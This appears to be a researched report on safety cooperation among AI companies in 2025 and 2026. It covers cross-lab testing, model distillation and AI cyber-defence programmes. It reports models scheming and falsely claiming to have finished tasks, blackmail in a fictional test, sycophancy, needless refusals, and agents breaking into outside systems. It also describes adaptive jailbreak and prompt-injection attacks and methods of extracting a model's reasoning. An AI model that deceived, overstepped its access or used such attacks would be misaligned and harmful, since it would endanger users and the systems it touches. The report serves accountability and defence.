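OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude followed its developer's instructions when a user contradicted them, whether it resisted jailbreaks, whether it invented facts, and whether it schemed, which here meant acting against instructions and lying about it. To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, on 13 artificial scenarios and ran each 100 times. In one, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it.

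| Tester and test | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: help with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied; o3 was cautious | Opus 4 resisted more than the GPT models; Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 |
| Anthropic: needless refusals in extreme scenarios | o3: about 4% of conversations | Sonnet 4: under 1% |
| Anthropic: blackmail in a fictional scenario | o3: 9% of runs; o4-mini: 1% | No directly comparable figure |
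| OpenAI: keeping a password secret | o3: perfect score | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: perfect score |
| OpenAI: factual questions without web access | o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors | Refused up to 70% of questions |
| OpenAI: scheming | o3 among the lowest rates; o4-mini weaker | Sonnet 4 among the lowest rates; Opus 4 weaker when reasoning |

Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". They judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better. They were most concerned about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When the testers' instructions encouraged cooperation, these models gave detailed help with drugs, explosives and planned attacks, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users too readily. In the worst cases, models from both companies came to endorse the delusions of simulated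 users who appeared to be mentally ill.

The 70% refusal rate has to do with how Claude handles doubt, and isn't necessarily a failing. In one of OpenAI's two factual tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. As a hypothetical example, if two models each get half their answers right, one that answers 30 questions out of 100 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while one that answers all 100 gives 50 of each. The model that answers every question is more useful to someone who checks the answers, but more dangerous to someone who doesn't.

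### How far to trust the results

Both companies warned against using the numbers to rank models. Each had designed its tests around its own products, which could distort a comparison in either direction. OpenAI's testers had found many of their trick conversations by attacking OpenAI models, then reused them word for word on Claude, so a good score for Claude could mean only that its weak points were elsewhere. Anthropic ran many tests in a text-only set-up that it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations there, which Anthropic blamed on its own set-up.

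Automatic scoring also caused problems. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read a large number of the answers themselves and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. It had sometimes marked Claude down for steering a harmful request towards a lawful answer, which should have counted as safe. To its credit, OpenAI published this correction even though it removed an apparent advantage for its own models.

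A company that tests a rival has a motive to find faults that a company testing itself lacks, and it knows where to look for them. But each of these companies knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings, which could easily have led both to soften their criticism. The reports contain enough unflattering detail about both companies to suggest that this did not happen, but readers cannot know what the companies chose not to test.

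Much of the exercise concerned safety in the broad sense. The tests for jailbreaks, misuse and leaked secrets directly concern security. Flattery and invented facts become security problems only if an attacker finds a way to exploit them.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before the reports came out. The company said GPT-5 was substantially better than its predecessors on sycophancy, invented facts and resistance to misuse, partly because of a new safety-training method. Bowman and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic tested after the exercise, had improved significantly over Opus 4 on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. Anthropic had also changed the standing instructions it gives Claude, to reduce sycophancy for many users.

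Neither company linked a specific fix to a specific finding by the other. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results generally matched problems it was already working on, and GPT-5 came out too soon after the tests for them to have shaped much of it. The benefit to the companies' testing was clearer. OpenAI valued Anthropic's unusual scenarios, some of which covered areas OpenAI didn't prioritise in its own testing, and Anthropic said it had learned how to improve its methods.

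After the exercise, OpenAI thought it was critical for AI companies to keep holding each other accountable, and suggested that independent and government evaluators could help standardise the tools. Anthropic expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing because it takes so much organisation. It preferred to publish tests that anyone could run, and had already released several. Published tests reach more developers than a private exchange does, including those outside the Forum, but a developer that runs one on its own model can still choose not to disclose a bad result.

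The greatest weakness of the exercise was its timing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that it covered only models the companies had already released. The public had been using them for weeks or months, so the findings came too late to stop or delay these releases, though they could inform the next model.

### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, before the two reports were published, it became public that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude through the API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI staff using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

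OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models at coding and creative writing. It had also compared how the models answered prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation, according to WIRED reporting cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, said that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice and helped improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision to block access disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic replied it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

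The same test can serve both purposes, so both positions are understandable. If OpenAI asks Claude 1,000 difficult questions and compares the answers with those of GPT-5, it learns which model is safer and also where GPT-5 has to improve to win customers. Anthropic offered to allow safety testing and forbid competitive use, but it also decided which tests counted as which. The joint reports still appeared later that month, so the dispute did not end the cooperation, but it showed that a company can test a rival's models only as long as the rival allows it.

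### A joint paper on defences that failed

In October 2025 researchers from all three companies published a joint paper. Six of its 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, and the rest came from universities and smaller organisations. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic author, had also worked on his company's half of the summer exercise, and Kai Xiao, one of the two from OpenAI, had helped to arrange the exercise. Much of this cooperation seems to depend on a few researchers who know each other.

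*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, to turn the model against its user. The researchers got past all 12 defences, and past most of them in more than 90% of attempts, although the developers of most had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

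The inventors had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works, adapts to it and has plenty of computing power. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. People succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks they were compared with succeeded in none.

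This finding limits what the Forum's members can gain from sharing collections of jailbreaks, which are lists of old attacks. Such a collection lets a company close holes that criminals may already be using. But if the company then tests its model against the same list and every attack fails, it has learned little about how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Members would probably gain more by also sharing how their testers find new jailbreaks, and the agreement seems broad enough to allow that.

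In the summer exercise, one of OpenAI's main jailbreak tests took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 known ways. Because the test was fixed, a persistent attacker might still have beaten a model that passed it. Anthropic's testing came closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend, because its simulated users changed their approach when a model refused.

The paper does not prove that the three companies' own products are defenceless. The researchers tested each defence in isolation, whereas a large developer can combine several and ban users who keep trying to break them. They also tested whether each defence could be broken but did not measure how much effort it took. That effort matters in practice because a defence that a well-funded team can beat may still deter most criminals. FAR.AI later found that the effort required differs enormously from one model to another.

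Unlike information shared through the Forum's private channel, the paper was public, so SpaceX, Chinese developers and university researchers could learn from it, but attackers could too. The companies could accept that risk more easily because the paper covered published defences and revealed nothing about their unreleased models.

### Talks on a binding agreement in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a second round of mutual testing, but no results have appeared. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had negotiated a legally binding agreement. According to a summary of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, lawyers for both sides had worked on the final terms early in the year. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded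 the deal before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment.

Other outlets implied that negotiations were still going on. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described them in the present tense, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that details might change as the talks continued. The present tense is probably a mistake, because the original headline used "neared", which suggests that the talks had taken place months earlier.

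The proposed terms would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models to look for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers, but barred it from keeping the other's data. Such a contract could have prevented a repeat of the August 2025 dispute, since neither company could have suddenly withdrawn the other's right to test. The ban on keeping data would have addressed the separate worry that a rival might use the test results to train its own models.

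But the agreement would have covered only models already on sale. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, so Anthropic could not have examined them even if both companies had signed in time. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, proposed in September that competing laboratories review each other's models before release. The proposal would cover unreleased models, but it would also require a company to show its next product to its closest competitors, and none of the three has agreed to that.

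Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has instead supported Amodei's idea of placing independent evaluators inside each company. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will be able to examine some models before release.

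## February to April 2026: joint action against model copying

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 because OpenAI was using it while preparing a competing product. Within 11 days in February 2026, both companies and Google disclosed that outsiders were using their models to train new ones without permission. By April, the three were sharing information about how to detect such training.

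### How distillation works

Suppose a developer has a model that is poor at programming. The developer generates 100,000 programming tasks, sends them to a stronger model and stores the answers. It then trains its own model on these pairs, adjusting the weights until the model produces similar answers. If the tasks are varied enough, the model also improves at tasks that were not in the collection. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, and it avoids much of the cost of producing good training examples another way.

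Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. A developer that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities. If the teacher rates a picture as 90% likely to show a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a car, the student learns more than it would from the word "dog" alone. Outsiders usually get only the finished output, so they need a great deal of it.

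The most valuable output is the chain of thought, the steps that a reasoning model writes out before its final answer. A student trained on those steps can learn how to approach a problem as well as its answer. Developers therefore usually hide the full chain of thought from customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes how copiers try to get it anyway. They tell the model to write out its reasoning, give it a piece of reasoning to correct, or ask it to grade answers and explain the grades. Grades are useful even without explanations. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt, and training reinforces what the student did in the highest-scoring ones.

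Distillation cannot reproduce a whole model. Toner explained that it lets a developer speed up or skip certain stages of training, so the copier still needs chips, engineers and a model to start from, unlike someone who steals the weights.

### What the companies permit

Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and its cloud business offers customers distillation tools. Some developers of open-source models allow distillation in their licences. Academics also distil commercial models for research, and the industry largely accepts this as long as the result does not compete with the original. The companies' terms forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. The technique is the same in each case, so a company can rarely tell from a single prompt whether a customer is breaking the rules.

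Breaking the terms is a breach of contract, but it is less clear that it is theft. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, has criticised public discussion for often assuming that it is. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, says that whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets is a novel question. It suggests that charges of unauthorised access may fit better, because the copiers used fraudulent accounts.

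### The February disclosures

OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February. It said that accounts linked to employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had been used to get around its access restrictions, including through third-party routers that hid where requests came from, and that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The News carried. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

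Google published its own findings on the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that the campaign aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It named no company or country and attributed such attempts to private firms and researchers around the world, which gives little support to the idea that only Chinese companies do this.

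Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on 23 February. The company accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
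| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading, answers that avoid censored topics | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 20% | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly 80% | Coding agents, use of tools | Technical traces; timing matched the company's public product plans |

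DeepSeek, the company at the centre of OpenAI's complaint, accounted for by far the smallest share of the exchanges, but their number is only a rough guide to their value. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces better training material than an ordinary reply. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

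Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, but it published totals and conclusions, not the underlying logs. It said that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and had confirmed some of the findings. OpenAI's separate complaint makes the accusation against DeepSeek more credible. Still, all the detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused.

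### How a company detects copying

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. According to Anthropic, the three developers used proxy services that resell access to Claude and other models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those from unrelated customers. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which would probably not look unusual for a working programmer.

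Companies therefore look for patterns across many accounts. Tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data. So do accounts that share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times. Anthropic has built automatic systems to find these patterns and tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers exploited most. Google also uses defences that can make Gemini's outputs less useful for training a student model, and Anthropic is developing similar ones.

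A high volume of prompts is, by itself, weak evidence of copying. FAR.AI's jailbreak tests used several hundred thousand prompts, which is in the same range as the campaign Google reported or the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A company that blocked every large automated series of prompts would also block independent testers. Hiding a model's reasoning from copiers also hides it from outside evaluators, as Anthropic found when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. Stronger protection against copying can therefore make outside scrutiny harder, unless the companies give evaluators special access.

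### What the three companies share

On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), The Star's version of the story, reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but it did not mention the Forum.

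Some accounts went further than the evidence. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security research institute in Washington, said that the three companies had announced a plan to cooperate and that it included public reporting. Bloomberg had not reported either claim.

The companies have good reason to share information, because each sees only the requests sent to its own models. In a hypothetical case, a copier needs 24,000 answers, and each company investigates once it sees 10,000 similar prompts. If the copier divides its prompts equally among the three companies, each receives 8,000 and none investigates, although together they would see all 24,000. A warning also helps after one company bans a network, because the copier is likely to turn to another company's model.

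The companies have not published a list of what they exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, has suggested sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other a customer's words. But changing a single word normally produces a different hash, and the copiers Anthropic described used many variations of each prompt, so patterns of behaviour are probably more useful against them.

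Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified under oath about the limits of this cooperation on 4 June, two months after the Bloomberg story. He said that the Forum had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, because of uncertainty about antitrust law (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

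Google's action against a proxy network in January shows what countering model copying might involve. Sandra Joyce, who leads the company's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that Google had disrupted IPIDEA, a service that routes traffic through household internet connections. More than 500 threat actors had been using it, some of them for distillation. She did not say how many used it for distillation, or how quickly they found a replacement. Copiers can use this kind of infrastructure against any of the companies, but Google acted before the reported cooperation began, so the disruption is not evidence that the cooperation works.

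Sharing information about copiers fits the earlier prediction that rivals will cooperate best against common outside enemies. A cheap copy of one company's model can take customers from all three, so even a selfish company would do better to warn the others about a copier it has blocked than to let the copier move on to them.

### Security or revenue

The companies and their supporters call copying a security problem because the safeguards may not carry over. A model trained on thousands of another model's programming answers can acquire the skill without learning the refusals, and the filters and monitoring stay with the original developer. If the copier publishes the new model's weights, anyone can run it unsupervised and cheaply remove any refusals that remain. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told Congress that no effort to protect American critical infrastructure would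 be effective without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation.

Anthropic also warned that foreign governments could use copied abilities for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The concern about military use has some basis. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security's article on sanctions. Those contracts show that the military wants DeepSeek's models, but not how much of the models' ability came from the United States.

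The argument about safeguards is sound, but it applies to any open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A Chinese developer that reached the same level without copying could release a model with equally weak safeguards, and a developer that did copy could add its own safety training. The particular danger of distillation is that such models arrive sooner, though nobody has publicly shown how much sooner. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but gave no measurement. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow so closely, and she stressed that their researchers are innovative.

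Critics say the companies are protecting their income. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's AI developers billions of dollars a year in profit. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero, and calls the report's talk of intellectual property theft somewhat loaded. Even Just Security's case for sanctions acknowledges the charge that American developers are hypocritical, since they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the campaign to American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

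The companies' own documents partly support the critics. Google wrote that distillation does not usually put ordinary users at risk and mainly threatens developers and service providers. Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already favoured. It reasoned that a shortage of chips limits both the training of new models and large-scale distillation.

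The companies very probably have both commercial and security motives. Their commercial interest is a reason for someone else to check their figures, though it doesn't make the security concern false. Toner recommended that the FBI and the intelligence agencies investigate whether Chinese companies coordinate their campaigns and whether the Chinese government helps them. She also warned that developers must not use the fear of copying as an excuse to withhold information about risks. The results of safety tests, for example, would help governments and the public much more than they would help a competitor build a model.

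### Government measures

Congress and the White House responded in April. Members of the House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

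On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in ..." of industrial-scale copying in a memorandum (PBS, 2026). He named no specific companies (Defense One, 2026). The administration promised to promote wider information sharing among developers, help them detect copying and explore ways to hold the copiers to account (Bloomberg Law, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*, 2026).

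The companies can close a copier's account, but a proxy service may open another within hours, so the copier risks very little. The government can impose penalties that the companies cannot. Just Security's article on sanctions proposes that the government first restrict exports to the three developers that Anthropic named, then sanction the executives and proxy operators involved, and finally block the developers' assets and dealings if the copying continued. The article concedes that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, asked for further measures that would link distillation to access to advanced chips.

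Toner was more cautious and thought a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example if companies moved staff away from detecting Chinese use of their models for cyberattacks. She preferred measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse.

In July 2025 the administration proposed an information sharing centre for AI, similar to those that banks and power companies use. According to FDD, a senior official at the federal cybersecurity agency said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for setting it up. When the companies began cooperating in April, they therefore relied on a channel that they controlled themselves.

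In July Kratsios, of the White House, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable while developing its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration defended open-weight models the same week. This suggests that the administration wanted to act against copying without restricting the models that many American businesses use. Also that week, members of both parties introduced a bill that would exempt cooperation against distillation from antitrust law.

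### The gap between open and closed models

The gap between closed American models and open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, was shrinking, according to estimates from mid-2026. One might expect it to widen if joint action were working well. Meserole gave one of these estimates at the June hearing, and Just Security reports another by the UK's AI Security Institute. Jack Cable, head of the software security company Corridor, told the same hearing that open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, according to Hendrix's transcript.

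| Estimate | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Meserole, June 2026 | Leading foreign and American models | 4 to 6, down from 12 to 18 |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | Open and closed models in cybersecurity | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Just Security's article on sanctions, 2026 | Chinese and American frontier models | About 7 on average since 2023 |
| Cable, June 2026 | Open-weight and frontier models | A couple |

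These figures support only tentative conclusions. Cable did not explain how he reached his estimate, and the British institute's figure covers a single field. Meserole's earlier figure of a 12-to-18-month lead is also hard to reconcile with Just Security's, which puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months.

None of the estimates isolates the effect of joint action. The gap depends partly on whether and when American companies release models. If a comparison counts only public models, a pause in releases can narrow the gap even if nobody copies anything. Chinese developers can also catch up through their own research or better access to chips. In January 2026 the United States eased its review of some advanced chip exports to China, and in February an American official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

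The mid-2026 estimates probably came too early to show whether better detection affected new models. Developers could still train on answers they had collected before April, so any effect might take months to appear. The comparison is also complicated because not every open-weight model is Chinese or depends on adversarial distillation.

The accusation against Moonshot is more direct evidence, though it concerns only one case. Anthropic had publicly identified Moonshot as a copier in February. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot still extracted useful material from a newer Claude model, so neither Anthropic's own defences nor the exchange of information stopped a developer the companies already knew about. These measures may still have made the copying slower or more expensive. Outsiders could tell only if the companies published how many exchanges copiers complete before losing access, and how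 often a rival's warning leads to a ban. Anthropic's figures from February could serve as a baseline.

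## April to August 2026: cyber defence and break-ins by the companies' own AI agents

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI and Google soon set up programmes for the same purpose. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations' systems.

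### What changed in software security

Attackers usually get into computers through vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let them do things its makers never intended. Until recently, few people could find serious ones in well-tested programs. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced a joint defence effort. Vijoy Pandey of the network company Cisco said at the time that finding such flaws used to take an expert weeks and now took a machine minutes.

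Finding and exploiting software flaws has also become cheap. In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working demonstrations that a user with limited rights could take over the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per demonstration. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has paid a $20,000 prize for a single one, though a prize does not directly measure the cost of producing it.

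Attackers and defenders can use the same ability, so Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start. In June it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. The value of the head start therefore depends on how many flaws people can fix in that time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, among them Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI is not on the list. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Google uses its competitor's model for its own security work and sells that model to other participants through its cloud business.

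Participants pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these charges, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet the company's security requirements before joining. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software an attacker could use to do the most damage. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

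Anthropic kept the model off general sale because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It restricted later versions too. The US government also intervened, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved.

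Glasswing's partners look for and repair flaws in their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic reports what it finds through coordinated disclosure, telling those who can repair a flaw before telling the public. The public normally learns the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. For some findings, one of six outside security firms first reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is. By November 2026, though, Anthropic had sent most of its reports to maintainers without this check, which is faster but leaves more room for false alarms.

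Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these findings. While a flaw is still secret, the ledger shows only a hash, a short code computed from the details. Once Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not changed them. The Frontier Model Forum has published nothing comparable about its members' exchange of threat information.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

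OpenAI chose wider access, selling GPT-5.5 to everyone with filters that block risky security requests and loosening those filters for people it has vetted. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), verified defenders meet fewer refusals when they review code, analyse malicious software or test repairs. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised mock attacks. OpenAI intended this version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. Users of GPT-5.5-Cyber must accept stricter identity checks, stronger account security and monitoring for misuse.

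OpenAI sells these models together with Codex, its programming tool, under the name Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presents it as a direct challenge to Anthropic's more tightly restricted model. The companies also compete to sell cyber defence.

On 22 June OpenAI added a programme for open-source projects with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers review the model's findings before maintainers see them, and help write the fixes. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, from which the engineers had filed 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports across 19 projects. These figures don't show how many of the submissions the maintainers accepted.

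Google followed on 21 July with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds, checks and patches vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026), Google planned to offer the model first to governments and trusted partners, through a code-repair agent called CodeMender. Other customers can run CodeMender with Google's ordinary models (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, *Now in preview*, 2026). TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its prices, its criteria for choosing partners or a date for general release.

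### Where the three companies work together

Each company decides for itself who may use its strongest security model. None has described a shared list of vetted users or a plan for dividing up the code to be searched for vulnerabilities. An applicant that Anthropic turns down, whether a small water company or a criminal with a convincing false identity, can try OpenAI.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in pooled grants for open-source security from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and three other donors. The total is less than 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic alone took in during the first half of 2026.

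The closest cooperation is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on 25 June with all three companies among the founding members. Akrites has a shared response team and a single procedure for disclosing flaws. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all find the same flaw, the maintainer should get one confirmed report with a tested fix, rather than three reports whose patches might conflict. Akrites will itself repair critical packages that nobody maintains any longer. The founders promised engineers, expertise and funding, but their announcement did not give a budget or staff numbers.

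Some open-source developers distrust the companies' motives. In a message quoted by Perez (2026) in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Eli Schwartz accused the Linux Foundation's corporate backers, including all three AI companies, of endangering the users of GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, and other projects. He also objected that members could pay their dues in credits for AI models. The Linux Foundation had promised that fixes would go back to each project on its maintainers' terms, and that Akrites would take over only where there was no active maintainer, which addresses the fear of a takeover. The complaint about credits has some force, because maintainers lack time most of all, and more use of AI models can give them more reports to read.

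### Repairs fall behind discovery

Companies that repair their own code have made quick progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Business customers using a weaker Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

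Open-source projects have been much slower. The figures below are for 2 November 2026. All but the last two rows come from Anthropic's published summary (2026). For the last two, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted the individual entries in the ledger, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

| Stage | Number of flaws |
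|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |
| Reported but not marked fixed, by VulnCheck's count | 4,866 |

The two counts of repaired flaws had already differed in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 in the summary and 202 in the ledger. Anthropic may be slower to update the individual entries, which it had done only in occasional batches. It had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine's questions when the article appeared. Depending on the count, maintainers had fixed between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them.

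Even by Anthropic's higher figure, fixing the remaining flaws could take years. If maintainers needed the seven months since April to fix 629 flaws, the other 4,458 would take about four more years at the same pace, while Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in 6 to 12 months. The four-year estimate is crude and probably too long, because many of the reports seem to have gone out only in the autumn. But maintainers would still have to work several times faster to fix all the flaws before rivals caught up.

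The first delay is in checking the possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only about one in six by November, and Anthropic says it has not yet reported many of the confirmed ones because it lacks the capacity. Maintainers then need time to fix the flaws. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, said that some critical projects have only a few unpaid maintainers or none. He also estimated that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to install a critical patch, so a flaw can remain dangerous long after maintainers have fixed it.

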